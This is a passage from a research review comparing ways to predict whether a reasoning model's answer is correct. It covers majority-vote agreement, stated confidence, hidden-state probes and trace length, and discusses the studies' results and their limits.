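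Each model attempted 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 traces across all models. The problems came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, AIME, AMC (the qualifying contests for AIME), and MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions on many subjects. Sampling settings and grading were the same throughout.

Althoubi measured the concentration of errors with a collision index, the probability that two wrong traces drawn at random from the same problem give the same answer. If a problem has $n$ wrong traces and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

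$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose six of the eight traces are wrong, so the denominator is 6 × 5 = 30. If all six give the same answer, the numerator is also 30 and the index is 1. If they split three and three, the numerator is 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12 and the index is 0.4. If all six differ, it is 0. Althoubi averaged the index over problems with at least two wrong traces:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
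|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The index is higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Its levels can't be compared between benchmarks, because wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond, which has three wrong options per question, and almost never on AIME. But even on GPQA-Diamond, the models repeat the same wrong option far more often than random picks would.

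The index could differ between the two modes because they get different problems wrong. With reasoning on, a model fails mainly on the hardest problems, and those might lead to repeated mistakes in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the index was higher with reasoning on in all nine, with a median rise of 0.12.

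The individual comparisons are imprecise. In the original analysis, four of the ten confidence intervals included zero, and the matched MATH-500 comparisons use about 20 problems each. The evidence is that the direction is consistent across two models and five benchmarks. Some of the repetition on MATH-500 may also come from the grader, because a model that always writes a right answer in a form the grader rejects would get an index of 1. Multiple-choice benchmarks largely avoid this problem because the answers are option letters, and the index rises on those benchmarks too.

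Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the three mathematics benchmarks, for instance from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This drop is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce different wrong answers.

### Fewer problems where the concentration matters

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes the model right more often. If at least half of the eight traces are correct, the vote almost always succeeds however the errors are distributed. The distribution matters when fewer than half are correct. With three correct traces, for example, the correct answer wins if the five wrong ones split two, two and one, but loses if all five give the same answer.

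Althoubi defines the danger zone as the share of problems for which fewer than half the traces are correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with reasoning on. The change was largest on the mathematics contests. On AIME, the 8B model's danger zone fell from 80% to 17%, while on GPQA-Diamond it fell only from 47% to 34%.

When at least one trace was correct but fewer than half were, voting seemed to do worse with reasoning models. The vote was right on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, partly because the reasoning models had few such problems. Reasoning probably makes the vote less likely to find the right answer when correct traces are in the minority, but it also makes that situation much less common.

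The overall gain from voting doesn't show this clearly, because it also depends on how much room a model has to improve. On MATH-500, going from one trace to eight closed an average of 25.0% of the gap to perfect accuracy for the four reasoning models and 24.9% for the other four. The average gains in accuracy were 1.1 and 3.5 points, respectively, because the reasoning models started at about 96% and the others at about 86%.

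The near-exact match is partly luck. Althoubi's starting figures use one trace per problem, and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, those traces happened to be less accurate than average. Starting instead from the average accuracy over all eight traces gives gains of about 21% and 23% of the available room, which supports the same conclusion. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models captured more of the room, 16% against 9%. This measure is imperfect because it counts problems the model never solves as room for improvement, but it is much less misleading than the raw gain when one group of models is already close to 100%.

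### Hard science problems

A wrong answer is more likely to get the most votes on difficult multiple-choice questions, where the options include plausible mistakes. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 traces for each GPQA-Diamond problem from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A vote over 64 traces had lower expected accuracy than a single trace on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy across all the problems, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

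Both results can be true because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. For example, suppose a model answers ten problems. On six of them, it picks the right option 20% of the time and one particular wrong option more often. On the other four, it picks the right option 60% of the time. A vote over many traces gets the first six wrong and the other four right, so accuracy falls from 20% to 0% on the six and rises from 60% to 100% on the four. Overall accuracy rises from 36% for a single trace to 40% with voting.

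The example also suggests a less alarming reading of Bahuguna's headline figures. Voting lowers accuracy on nearly every problem where the model's most common answer is wrong, unless the model never finds the right one. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time, so the 56.6% figure is roughly what one would expect and mostly reflects the model's weakness on this benchmark. For someone who cannot tell in advance which problems voting will hurt, it was still slightly better on average than using one trace.

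Even when at least three quarters of the traces agreed, the leading answer was often wrong. It was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen (59 problems) and only 28.6% for Llama (35 problems), close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna also tried accepting the leading answer from eight traces when at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This used fewer traces but changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always using 64.

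Voting lowered accuracy most often in chemistry, on 67% of the problems for Qwen and 69% for Llama. It did so least often in biology, on 37% and 42%, but the benchmark has only 19 biology questions.

Neither of these is a reasoning model. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but one was unavailable through the hosting service and the other two often reached the affordable token limit before answering. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's traces were correct on a third of GPQA-Diamond questions.

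In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models without reasoning training on trivia and science questions, and looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. A signal based on how much the samples varied had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 for separating the repeated errors from correct answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. Taking more samples from the same model would do little to expose the repeated errors. Using a different model might expose them, since only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same one. Probes on the original model's hidden states also detected them better than sample variation did,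 with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on questions from the dataset the probes were trained on.

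## What does a reasoning model's stated confidence reveal?

When a model repeats the same mistake in every trace, majority voting doesn't reveal the error. Stated confidence comes from a single attempt, so it could in principle be low even when all the traces agree. Its usefulness depends on how the model produces the number.

### Asking for a number

Prompts for stated confidence differ in their scale and in their instructions about what to consider. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models solve a problem, reason about how sure they were, and then pick one of ten bins, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

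Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared three ways of asking a model for a confidence score from 1 to 100. The model rated its confidence that the final answer was correct, the quality of its reasoning, or, treating the answer as fixed, its own doubt and hesitation. On mathematics, the AUROCs were 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69, respectively. When the model instead read the finished trace and scored it in a second pass, the best version reached 0.74, a gain that hardly justifies another run.

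Some models barely use the confidence scale. In an experiment from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off gave more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers a score of 100, so the scores can't rank those answers against one another.

### What training rewards

Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as an error. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so a model that writes 95% after every answer gets the same reward as one that writes accurate probabilities for the same answers. Any link between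 stated confidence and correctness therefore has to come from elsewhere in training.

The reward can include the number. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. One option is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

A model that states confidence $c$ in an answer can be scored with the penalty $(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$. This is smallest when $c = q$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The average penalty over many answers is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

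Xi and colleagues tried a reward of this kind on Qwen3-14B. In their longest run (437 steps), the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. This failure is weak evidence against the approach, because they had done little tuning and an earlier model they cite, trained in a similar way, reached a calibration error of 0.06 on trivia.

Even without such a reward, stated confidence seems to draw on some internal evaluation of the answer, though what that evaluation measures is an open question. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and found that information about confidence appears at the token just after the answer, before the model writes the number. When they copied the activations at that token from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one, the reported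 confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The activations also explained variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. The main experiments suppressed the chain of thought, but the researchers report similar evidence from one reasoning model, Magistral Small.

### Evidence that reasoning improves it

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

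Higher accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated, although overconfidence does less damage when more answers are right. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were about equally accurate, at 71.8% and 72.7%, but R1-Distill's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the Instruct model. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 compared with 0.769, so in this case reasoning mostly brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy and did little to improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

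Qwen3-32B should offer the cleanest test because the same weights run with reasoning on or off. But all 16 figures in the main tables for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model. This looks like a copying mistake, and it leaves both the on/off comparison and the exact count of 33 in some doubt.

The improvement is also less consistent on mathematics. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.842. But in the GLM-4 pair, the reasoning model had the lower AUROC on both mathematics sets. On the harder one, SuperGPQA, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.681 for the non-reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tends to state 95% confidence when its worked answer appears among the options. If the answer is missing, it picks the nearest option and states 85%.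 Both values are too high, but they rank the answers fairly well.

Several experiments suggest that the content of the reasoning affects how well calibrated the stated confidence is. Yoon and colleagues cut traces short at different points and asked for a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on in reasoning models, but not in non-reasoning models. Removing backtracking and the exploration of alternatives from a trace made calibration worse. Adding examples of such reasoning to the prompt helped the non-reasoning models, while telling a model to think about its own confidence helped much less. One explanation is that many failed checks and changes of direction in a trace give the model a basis for stating a lower confidence. Even so, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

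### Evidence that it tracks commitment

Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence is better at predicting if the model will submit its answer or if the answer is correct. First, the model answers a question and states its confidence. Then it gets its answer and reasoning again and either submits the answer to a fictitious user or replies "I don't know". The model's input doesn't mention this second step until after the model has stated its confidence. The measure is the AUROC of stated confidence for predicting submission minus its AUROC for predicting correctness.

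The experiment covered four reasoning models, including the closed Gemini Flash 3, on four benchmarks of factual and expert-level questions. The difference was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of 0.16. Stated confidence still contained some information about correctness, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77 across all the experiments, including those on non-reasoning models.

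The difference can be positive even when the stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 for 100 answers, 80 of them right, and 0.6 for another 100, 60 of them right. It submits an answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.7. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 1 for predicting submission and 0.62 for predicting correctness, a difference of 0.38.

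Kumaran compares stated confidence with the probability a model assigns to the answer option it chooses. In four non-reasoning models, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and it predicted submission about as well. The part of stated confidence that this probability could not account for still predicted submission, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. So in those models, stated confidence seems to contain a component that affects submission but has little to do with correctness.

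The same test works less well on reasoning models. Their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they write it, so the probability of the answer token is a poor measure of the evidence. Kumaran therefore also subtracted the part of stated confidence that correlated with whether the answer was correct, and the remainder kept about 87% of stated confidence's power to predict submission. But this could also happen if stated confidence were only an honest estimate of correctness. Two correct answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 still differ after this adjustment, and the difference would still predict which one the model submits. For reasoning models, the result is strong evidence that stated confidence predicts submission, but weaker evidence that it includes a separate commitment component.

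The activations of Gemma 4 31B, again with reasoning off, support the idea of a separate component. A linear probe applied just after the answer predicted the later decision to submit with an AUROC of 0.94, while a correctness probe at the same place reached only about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. The correctness probe did no better than a combination of the model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities, so hidden states do not always contain much more information about correctness than the outputs do.

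The findings of Yoon and colleagues and of Kumaran are compatible. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, while Kumaran compared how well stated confidence predicts what a model will do and whether it is right. Reasoning could make stated confidence more accurate while leaving it a better guide to the first than to the second. Kumaran found that the gap between the two was about the same size in both kinds of model, with a median of 0.13 without reasoning and 0.16 with it. Training may be part of the cause of this gap, since it can reward caution and a suitable tone whether or not they match the truth, but the experiments did not test this.

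### Adding more traces

Stated confidence can also be averaged over several traces or combined with the agreement rate. Del and colleagues tested both methods on three open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Their 17 tasks included GSM8K, 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, eight science and technical tasks and six humanities tasks. They sampled ten traces per question, then repeatedly drew subsets of one, two, five or eight traces.

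In each subset of $K$ traces, the most common answer wins, with ties broken at random. If $k$ traces give the winning answer, with stated confidences $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the combined score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{K} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i.$$

The first half is the agreement rate and the second is the average stated confidence. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

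| Tasks | Signal | 1 trace | 2 traces | 5 traces | 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement rate | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| AIME only | Stated confidence | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| | Agreement rate | – | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| | Combined | – | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.941 |
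| Science and technical (8 tasks) | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement rate | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| GPQA-Diamond only | Stated confidence | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| | Agreement rate | – | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.754 |
| | Combined | – | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

On average, combining both signals from two traces works better than using either signal alone with eight. On GPQA-Diamond and AIME, the combination with two traces only roughly matches the better single signal with eight, but it uses a quarter of the compute. The pattern is the same on the humanities tasks, but the scores are lower. There, the combined score is 0.749 with two traces and 0.770 with eight.

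Agreement does poorly with two traces because it can take only two values, 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. Its AUROC is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{agree} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})\big).$$

An AUROC of 0.663 on GPQA-Diamond means that the two traces agreed about 33 percentage points more often when the winning answer was correct than when it was wrong. Most pairs of questions are tied on agreement, and stated confidence breaks the ties. If both traces agree on each of two questions, but the average confidence is 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other, the combined scores are 0.95 and 0.80. Del and colleagues found that the two signals ranked questions least alike when there were few traces, particularly in mathematics, where combining them helped most. The weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were used.

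With the same number of traces, stated confidence beats agreement on most tasks. Agreement does better on law, on physics and engineering at eight traces, and on AIME, where its lead is largest but the evidence is weak. GPT-OSS-20B got 98.2% of the AIME problems right with eight traces, so its AUROC depends on about one wrong answer out of 60. Stated confidence beat agreement at eight traces, 0.952 to 0.897, for the DeepSeek model, which made many more mistakes. The prompt may also have put stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the main experiments used the instruction about doubt and hesitation, the weakest of the three on mathematics. Simpler wording substantially improved the results on AIME.

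GPT-OSS-20B's agreement rate was a much weaker signal at high reasoning effort than at low effort. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Stated confidence remained useful at both levels.

None of the signals changes which answer is selected, so these results are only about how much to trust that answer. The study also doesn't assess calibration, so a combined score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of answers with that score are right.

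### A probe against the stated number

Xi and colleagues compared a linear probe with stated confidence on the same traces. They sampled ten traces for each of 1,000 questions from four factual benchmarks, using Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. The prompt asked the models to reason about both the answer and their confidence, then give the answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The probe read the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, about 60% of the way up the layers. They trained it on data from 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions and used it unchanged on the other three benchmarks. Qwen3-32B graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples of the grades by hand.

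The probe won all 24 comparisons, covering two models, four benchmarks and three measures: calibration error, AUROC and Brier score. Its calibration error was between 5 and 38 times lower. These are the calibration errors for Qwen3-14B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
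| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy occur where the model is rarely correct but its stated confidence is high. On SimpleQA, its average stated confidence must have been around 0.7 or higher, although only about one in fifteen of its answers was correct.

Part of the probe's advantage comes from its labelled training data. To give stated confidence a similar advantage, Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA to fit a curve that converts each stated number into an observed accuracy. This cut the calibration error of stated confidence on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's, but its average error on the other three benchmarks was still 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. Rescaling also cannot improve how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.825, compared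 with 0.948 for the probe.

The gap was smaller on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the calibration error was 0.085 for stated confidence and 0.030 for a probe trained on the same type of question. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.127 for stated confidence and 0.089 for the probe. The probe still had the higher AUROC, at 0.857 to 0.729 on MMLU and 0.828 to 0.697 on MMLU-Pro. Neither signal helped much when the model kept choosing the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The average probe score for these answers was 0.67.

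The probe was much weaker at ranking different answers to the same question, so these results mainly show that it can separate questions the model can answer from those it can't.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

For mathematics, Xi and colleagues ran the trivia-trained probe on Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 traces without any retraining. The model wrote a readable score on only 70% of the traces, mostly because it put the number in braces on the others, so the comparison uses those 70%:

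| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Trivia-trained probe | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 |

The probe was far better at ranking answers but far worse at giving probabilities. This can happen if moving from trivia to mathematics lowers the probe's weighted sum by the same amount for every answer, which lowers every probability without changing the order. For example, answers that are right 98% and 80% of the time might get scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which are in the right order but much too low.

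The probe's scores on MATH-500 must have been mostly too low. Only about 6% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence could contribute at most about 0.06 to the calibration error of 0.398. Xi and colleagues attribute the error to the difference in accuracy between TriviaQA (73%) and MATH-500 (94%), but that can explain only part of it. If the average score had stayed near 0.73 and the scores had been too low by the same amount everywhere, the error would have been about 0.21. The average must have dropped to about 0.55 to 0.65, even though the model was more accurate on mathematics.

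The model's stated confidence had a low calibration error, but as a set of probabilities it was hardly better than a constant. The model was 94.4% accurate, so writing 99% after every answer would give a calibration error of 0.046, compared with the model's 0.045, and an AUROC of 0.5. Writing 94.4% every time would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.053, compared with the model's 0.052. Stated confidence did rank answers somewhat better than chance, but MATH-500 is too easy for this model to show whether it is overconfident when it fails.

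Someone who can check only a fixed number of answers should still prefer this probe to stated confidence. But someone who accepts only answers that score above 0.9 would reject a great many correct ones, unless they first used some graded mathematics traces to correct the probe's scale.

A model can also learn to write the probe's score. Xi and colleagues replaced the stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's trivia traces with probe scores and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited traces. On MATH-500, the new model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 and a calibration error of 0.053, although the fine-tuning data contained no mathematics. A control model trained on the original confidence values had an AUROC of 0.718 and a calibration error of 0.081. Both fine-tuned models were less accurate than the original model, at 90.4% and 89.7% against 94.4%, so the loss probably comes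 from the retraining and not from the probe scores.

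## Which signal best predicts whether a given answer is right?

AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the model and the share of correct answers. A fair comparison scores the same traces with every signal. Xi and colleagues did this for a probe and stated confidence, and the probe ranked answers better. Other studies have made same-trace comparisons with repeated sampling, token probabilities and trace length, and trace length is a surprisingly strong predictor.

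### A trained probe against untrained signals

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared more than a dozen signals on three open-weight reasoning models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small. They took 1,000 questions each from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple choice), MMLU-Pro and a trivia benchmark. One of their probes follows Zhang and colleagues' method and uses the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. For each benchmark, they trained this probe on 256 graded responses, used another 256 to choose its settings, and tested it on the rest.

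To represent repeated sampling they used semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. It is zero when all ten agree. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models and benchmarks:

| Signal | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same benchmark | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Trace length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
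| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on a different benchmark | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Token entropy is high when the model spreads its next-token probability over many options. The U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own method, measures how far the hidden state at the end of the reasoning points towards words of doubt, such as "unclear" and "inconclusive", and multiplies the result by the average token entropy. It needs no graded answers. For the last column, the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

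The probe trained on the same benchmark is well ahead in both columns. On the olympiad problems alone it scored between 0.80 and 0.87. But a probe trained on one benchmark and applied to another did worse than counting tokens, so the first probe's lead depends on training with graded answers to similar questions.

The comparison is a bit unfair to repeated sampling, because semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. Suppose nine of ten samples give 113 and the response being scored gives 97. The entropy is low, so 97 is treated as a confident answer even though at most one of the ten samples gives it. An agreement rate, which is the share of samples that match the response, would give 97 a low score.

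### Agreement on mathematics and science

Althoubi measured agreement directly, using eight traces per problem. The table compares agreement with trace length for the two Qwen3 models. The length figures for the other four benchmarks (AIME, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro) are approximate because they come from subtracting a reported drop from the MATH-500 score.

| Model | Agreement, MATH-500 | Agreement, other four | Length, MATH-500 | Length, other four |
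|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.939 | 0.830 | 0.865 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.869 | 0.838 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.956 | 0.893 | 0.854 | 0.73 |

Agreement is the best predictor in every case, but it requires eight traces, while length requires only one. Within the two Qwen3 pairs, agreement is also a little weaker with reasoning on, as one would expect if reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. But when Althoubi averaged over all four reasoning models and all four others, agreement was a very slightly better predictor for the reasoning models.

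The "last-token probe", one of Althoubi's twelve signals, can't serve as the missing comparison between agreement and hidden states. Althoubi lists it among signals computed from the model's own output, never says that it reads hidden states, and gives no layer or training procedure. The only AUROC reported for it is 0.466, which is below chance, and Althoubi doesn't name the model. The paper also has no table of AUROCs for the probability of the answer tokens and no results for the external reward model, a separate model trained to grade answers.

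The entropy of the answer tokens is an erratic predictor of correctness. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Token-level uncertainty seems more useful when measured over the whole trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* describes the shape of that uncertainty with a few features, such as its slope, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.807 on grade-school mathematics and logic puzzles.

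### Combining six signals

Althoubi combined six signals in a linear formula fitted on MATH-500: agreement, length, the probability of the answer tokens, their entropy, a count of hedging words and the unexplained probe. The combination should beat any single signal if they capture different things. Compared with agreement alone, it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.0118 across all five benchmarks, but lowered it by an average of 0.0003 on the four it was not fitted on.

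On those four benchmarks, the combination gained for three of the eight models, all of them reasoning models. The average change was about +0.014 for the four reasoning models and −0.015 for the other four. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, but the other signals may still help a little when the model reasons.

Agreement had the largest weight in all eight models. The probability of the answer tokens had a negative weight in all four reasoning models, and for Qwen3-8B the weight was −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off. Althoubi takes this to mean that high confidence at the answer token predicts an error once the model has reasoned. The weights don't quite establish that, because each weight in a combined formula reflects what a signal adds to the other five. A signal that predicts correctness when used alone can still have a negative weight.

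Del and colleagues improved on agreement by adding stated confidence. The null result doesn't contradict this either, because stated confidence was not among Althoubi's six signals.

Evidence from closed models is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals for GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the average of ten stated confidences and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did better than agreement on another measure, the error rate among the answers that remain as the least confident ones are discarded. Fifty questions are too few to make either ordering reliable.

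### Trace length as a free baseline

The number of tokens in a trace can serve as a confidence score, with shorter traces getting higher confidence. This needs no training, extra samples or change to the prompt.

Length predicts correctness partly because hard problems take more steps, but difficulty isn't the whole explanation. *ShorterBetter* (2025) examined problems that two small R1-Distill models solved in some but not all of ten attempts. Wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right attempts at the same problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter one. A few attempts that repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens could account for much of the difference, but length correctly signals failure in those cases too.

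*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared trace length with stated confidence on ten datasets, mostly of knowledge questions. On average, their AUROCs were within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. The researchers then put both signals on a common scale and added them. For the four models with 32 billion parameters, the sum beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Length also still helped predict correctness among mathematics problems that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult.

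The length bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, is not the main cause of this pattern. GRPO divides each answer's reward signal by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which could produce the pattern artificially. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this division, and length became slightly more informative in both cases. Its average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it.

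Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor signal of correctness before reasoning training, and concluded that the training changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi disagrees, because length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for non-reasoning models on MATH-500. The highest score, 0.929, was for Gemma-3-27B, a non-reasoning model. Althoubi attributes the conflict to answer format, since the AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice.

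Format can't be the whole explanation, because Devic and colleagues' datasets include trivia questions with free-text answers. A more likely reason is that competition problems need very different amounts of work, so even a model without reasoning training gives answers that vary in length with difficulty. A trivia question needs little work, and such a model answers it briefly whether or not it knows the answer.

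A probe could score well just by tracking length, since hidden states may well contain information about how far into a trace the model is. Zhang and colleagues' probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.84 on MATH, while length alone reached 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 across Althoubi's eight models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe scored intermediate answers from a different model. But if a probe does no better than length on the same answers, there is no reason to read the hidden states. When trained and tested on the same benchmark, Braun and colleagues' probe still scored 0.75 among responses of similar length, so it was picking up more than length.

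### Signals that are length in disguise

Counting hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" seems to predict correctness mainly because longer traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, Althoubi found that the count gave an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, with fewer hedges treated as higher confidence. To remove the effect of length, Althoubi ranked the traces by hedge count and by length, predicted the first ranking from the second, and kept only the part that length did not predict. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. A simpler correction, dividing the count by the trace's length, left an AUROC of 0.61.

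Braun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They counted words from a published list of 61 uncertainty terms in each reasoning trace. The count's AUROCs for the three models were 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, and among traces of similar length they fell to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.59. The remaining signal is weak but perhaps not zero. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), hedging was denser in wrong answers than in right ones on one set of puzzles, even after a correction for length, but not reliably on a second set.

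Whether to correct the AUROC for length depends on the purpose. The uncorrected AUROC is the relevant measure for someone deciding which answers to check by hand, because length is useful information for that decision. A researcher who wants to know whether hidden states contain information about correctness needs the corrected AUROC.

Length alone can also change other scores. Braun and colleagues asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 easy questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting while keeping the answer fixed. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, and scores that average it moved towards the value for the counting tokens. The doubt measure from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning changed only modestly.

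Problem difficulty can inflate a probe's score in a similar way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little predictive information beyond length, token confidence and question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

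### Medicine, finance and law

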